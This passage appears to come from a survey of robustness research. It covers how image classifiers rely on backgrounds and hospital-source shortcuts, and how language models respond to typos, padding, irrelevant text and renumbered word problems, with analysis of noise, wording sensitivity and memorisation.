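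More accurate networks were generally less easily misled by backgrounds, as the table suggests, though the pattern wasn't perfectly regular across the five. MobileNet scored 67.9% on ImageNet and ResNet-50 scored 77.6%, and ResNet-50's gap was less than half of MobileNet's. The better networks still used the background, and were somewhat better at guessing the class from it alone. They seem to have depended on it less because they improved faster at recognizing the object.

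Training on images with random backgrounds makes a classifier depend less on the background. It raised one network's accuracy on random-background images from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photos from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of that drop probably came from training on pasted images rather than from losing the background as a clue. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, where the background is still a useful clue, and it scored 75.0% on ordinary photos. That is 11 points below the network trained on ordinary photos, and using random backgrounds lowered the score by only about 2 more.

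### Mismatch by degrees

Xiao and colleagues tested networks that are now old, using backgrounds that were either from the right class or drawn at random. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 classifiers on backgrounds that fit the object to varying degrees. To build their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, they removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet scenes, filled the hole with the help of image-editing software, and checked each result by eye. The benchmark also includes a library of cut-out objects from 918 categories.

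To measure how well an object fits a scene, they used the classifiers' own notion of similarity. The last layer of a classifier stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each category, and an image receives the category whose vector best matches its features. Categories that look alike tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. If u_i and u_j are the vectors for categories i and j, the distance between them is

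D = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. The researchers calculated these distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked every category by its distance from the object that used to be there. If the scene once held a hen, other birds come early in the ranking. They call the result semantic distance.

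The researchers pasted objects into 260 of the scenes, making 953,862 test pictures. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. All 35 models were less accurate at the 25 farthest ranks than at the 25 nearest, with drops of 9 to 19 percentage points and an average of 14.5. Part of the decline occurred because harder objects turned up at greater distances. After the researchers adjusted for the position and size of the objects and for the difficulty of each scene and cut-out, the average decline was 9.9 points.

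The models included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions instead of fixed categories. It classifies a photo by choosing the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a hen". Its performance declined with semantic distance, as the other models' did, even though people usually write captions about the animal, which might have taught CLIP to separate the animal from its surroundings.

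When scenes contained no object, six representative models still named the missing one correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. Many wrong answers were close. For example, a model may not identify the bird missing from a forest scene but still favour birds over other categories. About a quarter of the wrong answers fell among the 25 categories nearest to the missing one, compared with about 3% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

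In 76 of the 260 scenes, contrary to the average, accuracy tended to rise as the object became more foreign. This rise was more common in human settings, while most natural scenes, such as forests and seas, made foreign objects harder to recognize. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a room or a street creates weaker expectations about what belongs in it, but they have not tested this.

The smooth decline also depends on how one measures distance. When the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, accuracy first fell and then rose again as distance increased. The results therefore show that an object is harder to recognise in a scene associated with categories that classifiers find very different from it, but not that stranger combinations are always harder. Using classifiers to measure the distances could have made this finding circular, but accuracy also fell for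 model families that had not contributed to the measure, by 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the models that had.

Pasting objects into new scenes introduces flaws that better measurement can't remove. Bersch and colleagues placed objects at random positions, at up to half the width and height of the scene, so an object may hang in mid-air or be an implausible size for its surroundings. Cut-outs can be ragged, and filled-in scenery can look odd. Accuracy was lower on even the best-matched composites than on the original photos, and the researchers warn against attributing that difference to context. Comparing near and far composites is safer because both were edited the same way.

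### Found in the image but missing from the answer

A classifier can mislabel an image because it failed to detect the object, or because it detected the object but the background had more influence on the answer. Bersch and colleagues examined the internal workings of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. As the patches pass through the network's layers, a separate summary vector collects information from them, which the network uses to classify the image. The researchers also applied the network's last layer to each patch to see which category that patch would have supported.

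In some failures, which the researchers call "found but lost", many patches supported the right object but the summary's top category was wrong. The right category was still among the summary's top five in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place.

To test whether the information was usable, the researchers wrote a rule for choosing between the top two answers. It switched to the runner-up when the scores were close, the categories were sufficiently different, and the patches supporting the runner-up formed a tighter cluster. On 75,000 composites, the rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. It also happened to fix some other errors, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the rule's settings on those same pictures, so the gain on new ones could be smaller, but the same settings also improved four other transformers.

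These cases show that some background failures occur because the network doesn't combine information it already has. But as scenes became more foreign, the errors that increased were those in which few patches supported the object, so these cases don't account for most of the decline with distance.

### Photographs without editing

Natural photos avoid the problems of pasting, but several things again change at once. For ObjectNet, the test set on which D'Amour's ResNet copies made such different errors, paid workers photographed household objects against many backgrounds, from many angles and in unusual positions. Leading models of 2019 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

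That fall in accuracy became a famous measure of brittleness, but part of it came from clutter. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, noted that ImageNet photos usually show one object while ObjectNet photos often show several, so a model that names the table under the teapot is marked wrong. Borji drew boxes around the intended objects in 18,574 ObjectNet images and gave the models only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original results, and 20 to 30 points higher when Borji used the same code to test both the full and cropped images. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap to ImageNet remained, and Borji found that many of the photos were hard for people too.

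For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) searched the web for ten kinds of object in unusual places, with queries such as "bird indoors", and had workers label the location, weather and time of day. Eight popular models were less accurate on photos with at least one uncommon attribute than on common ones, by between 21.6 points (CLIP) and 29.8 points (ResNet-50). Unusual locations lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 points and unusual weather by 17 to 23. Darkness lowered accuracy by at most 12 points and did not affect CLIP.

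Some of these errors are more reasonable than they sound. One model labelled a photo of a ship at sea "seashore", which is an ImageNet category. FOCUS counts the answer as wrong because the photo's label is "ship". The model relied on the scenery, but it had also received no instruction to name the vehicle instead of the place. When Kattakinda and Feizi retrained only the final layer of the networks on their photos, accuracy on the uncommon ones improved greatly, by 40 points for one vision transformer on photos with one uncommon attribute. Retraining also fitted the networks to the test's ten labels, so the gain combines better use of the object with adaptation to the task. In either case, the earlier layers already held much of the information needed.

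### CLIP and the polar bear on grass

CLIP had held up unusually well on ImageNet's variant test sets. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that those sets target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and that CLIP may have different ones. They built the CounterAnimal dataset from photos of 45 kinds of animal on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and, for each animal, chose one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

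Across all the animals, the same model fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. This figure is inflated, because the researchers chose the photos by that model's own errors. The other models give a fairer picture:

| Model | Common background | Rare background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP model used to choose the photos | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| Large CLIP model trained on filtered data (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
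| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |
| MiniGPT4, an early chatbot with vision (choosing among 20 names) | 48.0% | 39.7% | 8.3 points |
| SigLIP2, a newer model of the CLIP type | 95.5% | 89.4% | 6.1 points |

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy, as did models trained on carefully filtered images. More training images alone did not reliably help. Models trained on ImageNet usually did better than CLIP models, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that CounterAnimal captures patterns specific to CLIP. But a test built from one model's failures will tend to be harder for closely related models, so it can't show which type of model depends more on backgrounds in general.

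The SigLIP2 figures come from *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024, revised 2025). SigLIP2 correctly classifies nearly nine in ten photos with rare backgrounds, a large improvement on the first CLIP models. Its error rate on these photos is still 10.6%, more than twice the 4.5% on photos with common backgrounds.

It is less certain that the backgrounds cause these errors than the name CounterAnimal suggests. If they did, showing a model only the animal should close the gap. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped the photos to the animals, SigLIP2's gap narrowed only from 6.1 points to 5.8, with scores of 94.2% on the common set and 88.4% on the rare one. They note that the cropping program had trouble with some animals, such as thin spiders. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a similar result for two CLIP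 models, whose gaps of about 10 and 6 points barely changed when a method for isolating the object was applied.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors one by one. To find which regions of a picture CLIP's answer depended on, they blocked its access to one region at a time and measured how much the match between picture and answer weakened. By this measure, background-driven errors were almost as common in the easy set (6.23%) as in the hard one (7.26%). More often, CLIP had relied on the animal itself but confused it with a similar species, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. Flamingos differed between the sets in pose as well as background, since an animal photographed in the sky is usually flying.

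CLIP may still depend on backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet categories into 20 new settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. Part of it may come from the editing itself. Together, the studies support the view that backgrounds affect accuracy, though unevenly, and show that a drop between two sets of natural photos can overstate the effect.

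We have the least evidence about current chatbots, the systems most people now use. The 35 models in ImageNet-OOC1k are classifiers, which must choose one of ImageNet's categories. Wang and colleagues did test two chatbots, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA, but these were far weaker than current ones. A chatbot can describe both the animal and the beach in one reply, so it has less need to choose between them. The classifier results are a reason to test current chatbots on unusual scenes, but we can't infer from them how often those chatbots fail.

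### Chest X-rays from another hospital

In medical imaging, the hospital that took the picture can act as the background. The pneumonia detector described earlier, which could recognise hospitals by marks such as metal tokens, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health, and tested them on X-rays from both institutions and from Indiana University.

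The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model trained on scans from both institutions reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those institutions, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

About 34% of the training scans from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could tell the two sources apart with more than 99.9% accuracy. Scoring every Mount Sinai scan above every scan from the other site would produce an AUC of about 0.86 without examining the lungs. The model's AUC of 0.931 therefore included a large advantage that could not exist in Indiana, where all the scans came from one place.

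The researchers tested this explanation by changing the mix of training scans. When both training sites had the same rate of pneumonia, the model did about as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from those sites. When they made the disease ten times as common at one site, the model's score rose on scans from the training sites but not on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than a drop in score at a new hospital, which different machines or patients could also cause, because the researchers created the shortcut themselves and measured its effect.

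In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in systems for detecting COVID-19. Many of these systems learned from collections in which the COVID-19 scans and the healthy scans came from different sources. They scored well on held-out scans from the same collections but much worse on scans from other hospitals. The features that influenced their answers included text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. Such features helped the systems identify a scan's source, so high scores on the original tests didn't show that they could detect the disease.

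### Using context without depending on it

A classifier that ignored the background would avoid these failures but lose useful information. Janouskova and colleagues criticise the habit of calling every link between an object and its background spurious. In one of their examples, a pictured dog is almost impossible to identify without recognising its owners. In another, the background is misleading, because a classifier that relies on snow might mistake a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa for a snow leopard.

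One proposal uses a detection program to find the object, then has one classifier label a crop of the object and another label the whole photo. A simple rule combines their answers. In the most cautious version, the system uses the object classifier's answer whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise uses whichever answer has the higher confidence. The background can therefore help identify a blurred or distant object, but it can't change the answer when the object classifier's confidence is above the threshold.

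Combining a whole-photo classifier with an object classifier improved accuracy on a set of ImageNet photos with strong links between objects and scenes, and on a companion set with unusual scenes. On the usual scenes, the whole-photo classifier scored 97.3%, the object classifier 97.8%, and the best combination of the two, chosen on validation data, 98.9%. On the unusual scenes, the scores were 81.3%, 85.9% and 88.8%. Combining any two classifiers tends to help a little, so Janouskova and colleagues also paired two whole-photo classifiers and two object classifiers. On the unusual scenes, these pairs scored 82.9% and 86.6%, less than the mixed pair. The test was easier than real use because the detection program was given the name of the object it had to find.

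The same comparison weakens another of their results. For photos of fungi, where the surroundings can be informative, combining an object classifier with a whole-photo classifier raised average accuracy across species from 43.2% to 48.3%. But combining two whole-photo classifiers raised it to 48.5%, so the gain may not come from treating context separately. There is stronger evidence for context in a version where the researchers supplied the habitat where each fungus was found as written information, which raised the object classifier's accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%.

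The usual test data may not show how much a classifier should rely on the background. Janouskova and colleagues tested their method on artificial pictures of dogs in which each breed had one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The whole-photo classifier was right on 99.9% of held-out pictures with the old backgrounds but only 43.2% of pictures with the new ones. The object classifier scored 91.3% on the new backgrounds, as did the cautious rule. When the researchers used the held-out pictures to choose a rule, the chosen rule scored only 43.0% on the new backgrounds, because relying on the background had not lowered accuracy on the held-out pictures.

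## Language models when a question is reworded, renumbered or padded

A misspelling or paraphrase usually leaves the correct answer to a question the same. An edit that does so is called a *meaning-preserving change*. For example, the answer is still Paris when a question asks for the capital of "Frnace". A model that works out its answer from what the question asks should give the same answer after such an edit.

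A change in a model's answer has three possible causes. The first is noise. A language model usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two tries. The second is sensitivity to wording, where the edit itself pushes the model towards a different answer. The third is memorization. If the original question was in the training data, the model may have reproduced a memorized answer, and it has no such answer for a version that wasn't in the data.

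### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, a project led by Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made four kinds of meaning-preserving edits to eight standard benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of their eight models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Kind of edit | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
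| Word-level changes | typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | quotation marks or blank lines around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | an added persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | different words or sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

*Brittlebench* reports that average accuracy fell by up to about 21%. In its table, only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, lost that much, and only when questions were padded. Padding lowered the accuracy of the two commercial models by less than 2 points. Each figure is for the most damaging edit of its kind, so it is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would lose.

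Word-level changes had a larger effect. They lowered the scores of all eight models by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and the large models had little advantage. The researchers also checked whether the typos had made some questions unanswerable. A language model judged 100 examples of every edit on every benchmark, and three experts judged samples of the riskiest edits, such as deleting common words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, all the crucial information survived.

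Paraphrasing the questions barely hurt any model's performance except GPT-5's. The researchers had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, and note that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to read than the original because it standardises the language. A question reworded by a person in a hurry could be harder to read.

The researchers measured GPT-5's losses with the model set to minimal reasoning, which saved computing costs but meant it answered almost immediately. They describe its results as a lower bound on its performance. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

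Some apparent brittleness comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation to rigid scoring methods. A program that looks for one exact answer, for example, will reject a correct answer worded with a synonym. They concluded that modern models are more robust to changes of template than earlier work had suggested. Their result doesn't explain the typo losses in *Brittlebench*, but it is a reason to doubt the padding figures for small models, which may have trouble with the answer format as well as the question.

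The edits also changed how the models ranked against each other. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six downloadable models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change, including swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. A rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely, better measures the size of the change. Among six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. When the prompt contained no worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to about two such swaps. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed the order much more, giving correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

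### Dividing the variation

Some questions are hard for a model however anyone words them, and others depend on the wording. To measure the two effects separately, Romanou and colleagues record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one, and split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance of the questions' average scores, which is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard. V_prompt is the variance across versions of the same question, averaged over questions. The brittleness score is the share V_prompt / Var(Y).

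A small invented example has four questions in four versions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance across versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

V_prompt is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. The averages 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 also have a variance of 0.125, so V_item is 0.125 and the brittleness score is 50%. Yet accuracy is 50% in every column, so someone who compared only those four scores would think that wording made no difference.

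Most of the downloadable models in *Brittlebench* had brittleness scores of roughly 50%, and the commercial ones had scores above 25%. The score is V_prompt as a share of total variance, which can be tiny, so a high score doesn't mean that a model often fails. For example, a model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half of their versions would have an average accuracy of 99%. Its total variance would be 0.0099 and its V_prompt 0.005, so its brittleness score would also be about 50%. Similarly, wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to many models having reached a similar level on the test.

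The researchers ran each version only once, so V_prompt includes both the effect of wording and any variation that would appear if a model answered the identical question twice. They therefore treat V_prompt as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### Meaningless text before the question

Researchers can estimate the noise by asking each question many times. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Robustness*, using benchmark questions with a block of nonsense placed before them. Each block was 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or about 21,000 characters, and consisted of made-up words of three to eight random letters.

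They put each question to a model 20 times on its own and 20 times after nonsense, using ten different blocks twice each. For question i, the change Δ_i is the share of right answers with the nonsense minus the share without it. They then calculated two measures:

- *Instability* is the average size of Δ_i over all questions, ignoring whether the change was for better or worse.
- *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most.

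Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. With nonsense added to the questions, it gets five of those 80 wrong and five of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its instability is 10% because ten of the 100 answers have changed. Its worst-tail degradation is 50%, because the ten worst-affected questions are the five it now gets wrong and five whose results stayed the same.

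Both measures would be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, it might be right 8 times in one set of 20 tries and 12 times in the next, a difference of 20 percentage points. Two such sets differ by about 13 points on average through chance alone. Instability includes all these differences, while worst-tail degradation includes only the largest drops. To estimate how much of each measure was due to chance, the researchers took only the answers given without nonsense, repeatedly drew simulated "before" and "after" groups from them, and calculated both measures on those groups. They then subtracted the average simulated result from the real one.

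These are the corrected results for GPT-5.5, the steadiest of the models that ran without any reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 63.8% | +0.6 points | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.9% | 0.0 points | 1.4% | 4.3% |
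| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 50.0% | −0.9 points | 2.4% | 11.0% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, but the model did better on some questions and worse on others. On MMLU-Pro, gains and losses add up to 2.4 questions per hundred and differ by 0.3, so the model lost the equivalent of about one question in a hundred and gained slightly more than one. This effect is small for a user with a single question, but a program that asks the model thousands of questions and acts on each answer would encounter it regularly.

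Other models were much less steady. On GPQA, Mistral Large 3's average accuracy fell only 3 points, but its worst-tail degradation was 53.2%. Average accuracy isn't always stable either, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose 8.5 points on the same benchmark.

Faulty questions don't explain the changes, since the same ones should then have troubled every model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between one model's changes and another's averaged 0.00, and answers to questions that other models had flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change. A model's own uncertainty predicted the changes slightly better. Answers that already varied without the nonsense tended to shift more, but in no particular direction. Removing bad questions from the benchmark would therefore not fix the problem, and testing one model doesn't show which questions will trouble another.

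Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to produce some instability, so the effect does not depend on having thousands of invented words. Ordinary web pages also produced some. The added text that produced the most was a conversation in which the model had just answered 20 other questions. This matters because chatbot users often ask unrelated questions one after another.

### What longer reasoning changes

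GPT-5.5 answered these questions without reasoning first. When Zhang and colleagues let its predecessor, GPT-5.4, reason a little on MMLU-Pro, its instability and worst-tail degradation fell sharply and nearly matched GPT-5.5's. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further in either model. Asking an older model, GPT-4.1, to work step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, which requires little reasoning, its worst-tail degradation fell less, from 11.8% to 7.6%.

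At high effort, GPT-5.4 almost stopped making the calculation errors that the nonsense had caused, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Reasoning helped less with typos. In *Brittlebench*, working step by step reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy loss from three kinds of word-level damage only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38. Accuracy rose on both damaged and undamaged questions, so the gap stayed about the same. Perhaps reasoning helps most when the model reads the question correctly but then makes a mistake while working out the answer. Romanou and colleagues also found that damaged questions led to worse reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

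Training a model to a higher score doesn't necessarily make it more stable. The finished chat version of Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on MMLU, compared with 58.5% for the base model, but the chat version's worst-tail degradation was also higher, at 40.7% compared with 24.5%.

### Alice and her brothers

None of this shows whether the model solved the original question or remembered it. Benchmarks such as MMLU have been on the web for years, so it is hard to rule out that the model saw the questions in training. New questions avoid this problem, and if they are easy enough, failures are hard to attribute to difficulty.

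In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions that differ only in the numbers, none larger than 7, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

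The original GPT-4 got one version of the question right nearly every time and another almost never. With 60 tries per version, the standard error of a success rate is at most 6.5 points, so noise can't explain the gap. The pattern was the same whether the researchers asked for only the answer or told GPT-4 to think carefully. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models were below 40%, and several never gave a right answer.

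In an example from *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The model confidently answers four instead of five, a typical mistake that leaves out Alice herself.

Perhaps the models had trouble reading the numbers or following family relations. To find out, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence of the problem and changed the question:

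| Control question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | following the family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there? | M + 1 | counting Alice as a girl |

Models that had almost always failed on the original problem did well on the control problems, and the large swings between versions mostly disappeared. The last control even has the same answer as the original. The models could evidently do each step, but they couldn't reliably combine them to see that Alice is one of her brother's sisters. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes from only a few problem templates.

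The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved all four versions almost every time, and it did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But it often failed on a similar, still unpublished problem that included both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that the public problem had leaked into the model's training data, so they tried to reproduce the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Before this training, its success rate was near zero. Afterward, it solved most of the original versions and the Bob version, but it still did badly on the one with both names.

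The Llama experiment proves that leakage can produce this pattern, including success on slightly altered copies, but not that it did so in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The problem had been public for only about a month when Anthropic released the model, which left little time for it to enter the training data. The model may have been better than its predecessors at the original problem but still not good enough to solve the variant.

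Reasoning models did better, though unevenly. For these, Nezhurina and colleagues used a newer version of the problem about male and female friends, and compared the results with scores on two mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
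| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The last model solved nearly three quarters of the competition problems but almost none of the problems about Alice's friends. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also found that scores swung widely between versions of a problem for models trained on another model's reasoning, although these models did much better on average than non-reasoning models. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, scored above 70% on the harder Alice problems, and their scores varied little between versions. Their training data are secret, so leakage is possible for them too.

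All these models date from 2024 or 2025. The closest evidence on current ones comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which groups simple problems into families and uses a strict score that requires repeated success within a family. At its highest reasoning setting, which used an average of about 200 reasoning tokens per problem, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3% of the mathematics families. At its low setting, which used an average of 14, it passed 57.2%, even though its accuracy on single attempts across all subjects was 94.9%. A leading model can now be very consistent on easy mathematics if it can generate about a paragraph of reasoning per problem.

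### The same problem with new numbers

The Alice problem is a single puzzle. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and made them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 ways to produce 5,000 new problems. New numbers change the answer, so the problems don't strictly keep their original meaning. But the steps to the solution stay the same, so a model that knows them should do about equally well.

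The researchers, most of them at Apple, also made a set in which each problem contains a remark that has no bearing on the answer. These are results for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
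| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names. They hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data. The paper became a standard reference for that view, but its results don't support such a general conclusion, since GPT-4o lost 0.1 points on the new versions and o1-mini gained 1.5.

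The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. That is a plain mistake, though other items are less clear-cut. One asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A pupil who assumes that a word problem mentions only what matters might subtract the donations too. The remarks test whether a model can dismiss information that looks useful, which is harder than handling new numbers.

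Critics have focused on the drop in scores when names and numbers are changed. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial on the ICLR Blogposts site, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the original analysis treated a model's score on the 100 old problems as exact, when it is an estimate. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.0% on the old problems and 91.7% on the new ones. With 100 problems, the standard error of the first score alone is 2.2 points, so the 3.3-point difference could easily be chance. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

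Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the old ones, and after the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. When the models wrote short programs to do the arithmetic, large numbers stopped predicting errors. The drop therefore came partly from harder arithmetic. For just two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers could find no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

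A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. For 21 of the 25 models in the first study, the score on the old problems was towards the top of the range of scores on the new versions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models faced the same 100 templates, and larger numbers in the new versions would lower all their scores together. The reanalysis by Długosz and colleagues covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and none was recent.

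*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) kept the new numbers small. A language model expressed each problem as a formula, chose new numbers and listed the words to change. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36. A program calculated the new answer from the formula, and automatic checks rejected any problem whose text no longer matched the formula.

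The researchers started from problems that GPT-OSS 120B had answered correctly. Of 732 altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS 120B answered 87.8% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. They report these results as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%.

That starting point is too high for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4, because the altered problems all came from those GPT-OSS had solved. GPT-OSS originally solved 1,885 of the study's 2,000 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659. If GPT-OSS solved every problem that DeepSeek-R1 did, DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy on the 1,885 was 88.0%; otherwise it was lower. Its accuracy therefore fell by no more than about 7 points, if the 732 altered problems are typical of the 1,885. The same calculation gives Gemma 4 an original accuracy of at most 86.3% and a drop of no more than about 12 points.

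The 12-point drop for GPT-OSS may also have other causes. Some of its original right answers may have been lucky, and the study doesn't report how often it would solve the unaltered problems on a second try. Some faulty problems may also have passed the automatic checks, which rejected 61% of the GSM8K candidates. On two benchmarks with shorter, more regular problems, GPT-OSS solved 98.8% and 100% of the altered versions, so new numbers alone evidently don't make it fail. It has trouble only when the story is longer and more varied. Memorised answers alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, unless far more of GSM8K had leaked into the training data than of the other two benchmarks.

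### Telling the causes apart

Noise, sensitivity to wording and memory can all lower a score on altered questions, but they leave different traces elsewhere:

| Cause | The same question again | Reworded, with the same answer | New numbers, equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | answers vary | answers vary just as much | average accuracy stays the same |
| Sensitivity to wording | answers stay the same | some answers get worse and others better | accuracy swings between versions |
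| Memorised items | answers stay the same | close copies mostly stay right | accuracy falls |

It is hard to alter a question without changing its difficulty. The larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*, for example, can make the arithmetic harder. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the altered question easier than the original, so that harder arithmetic or a more tangled story can't explain a fall in accuracy.

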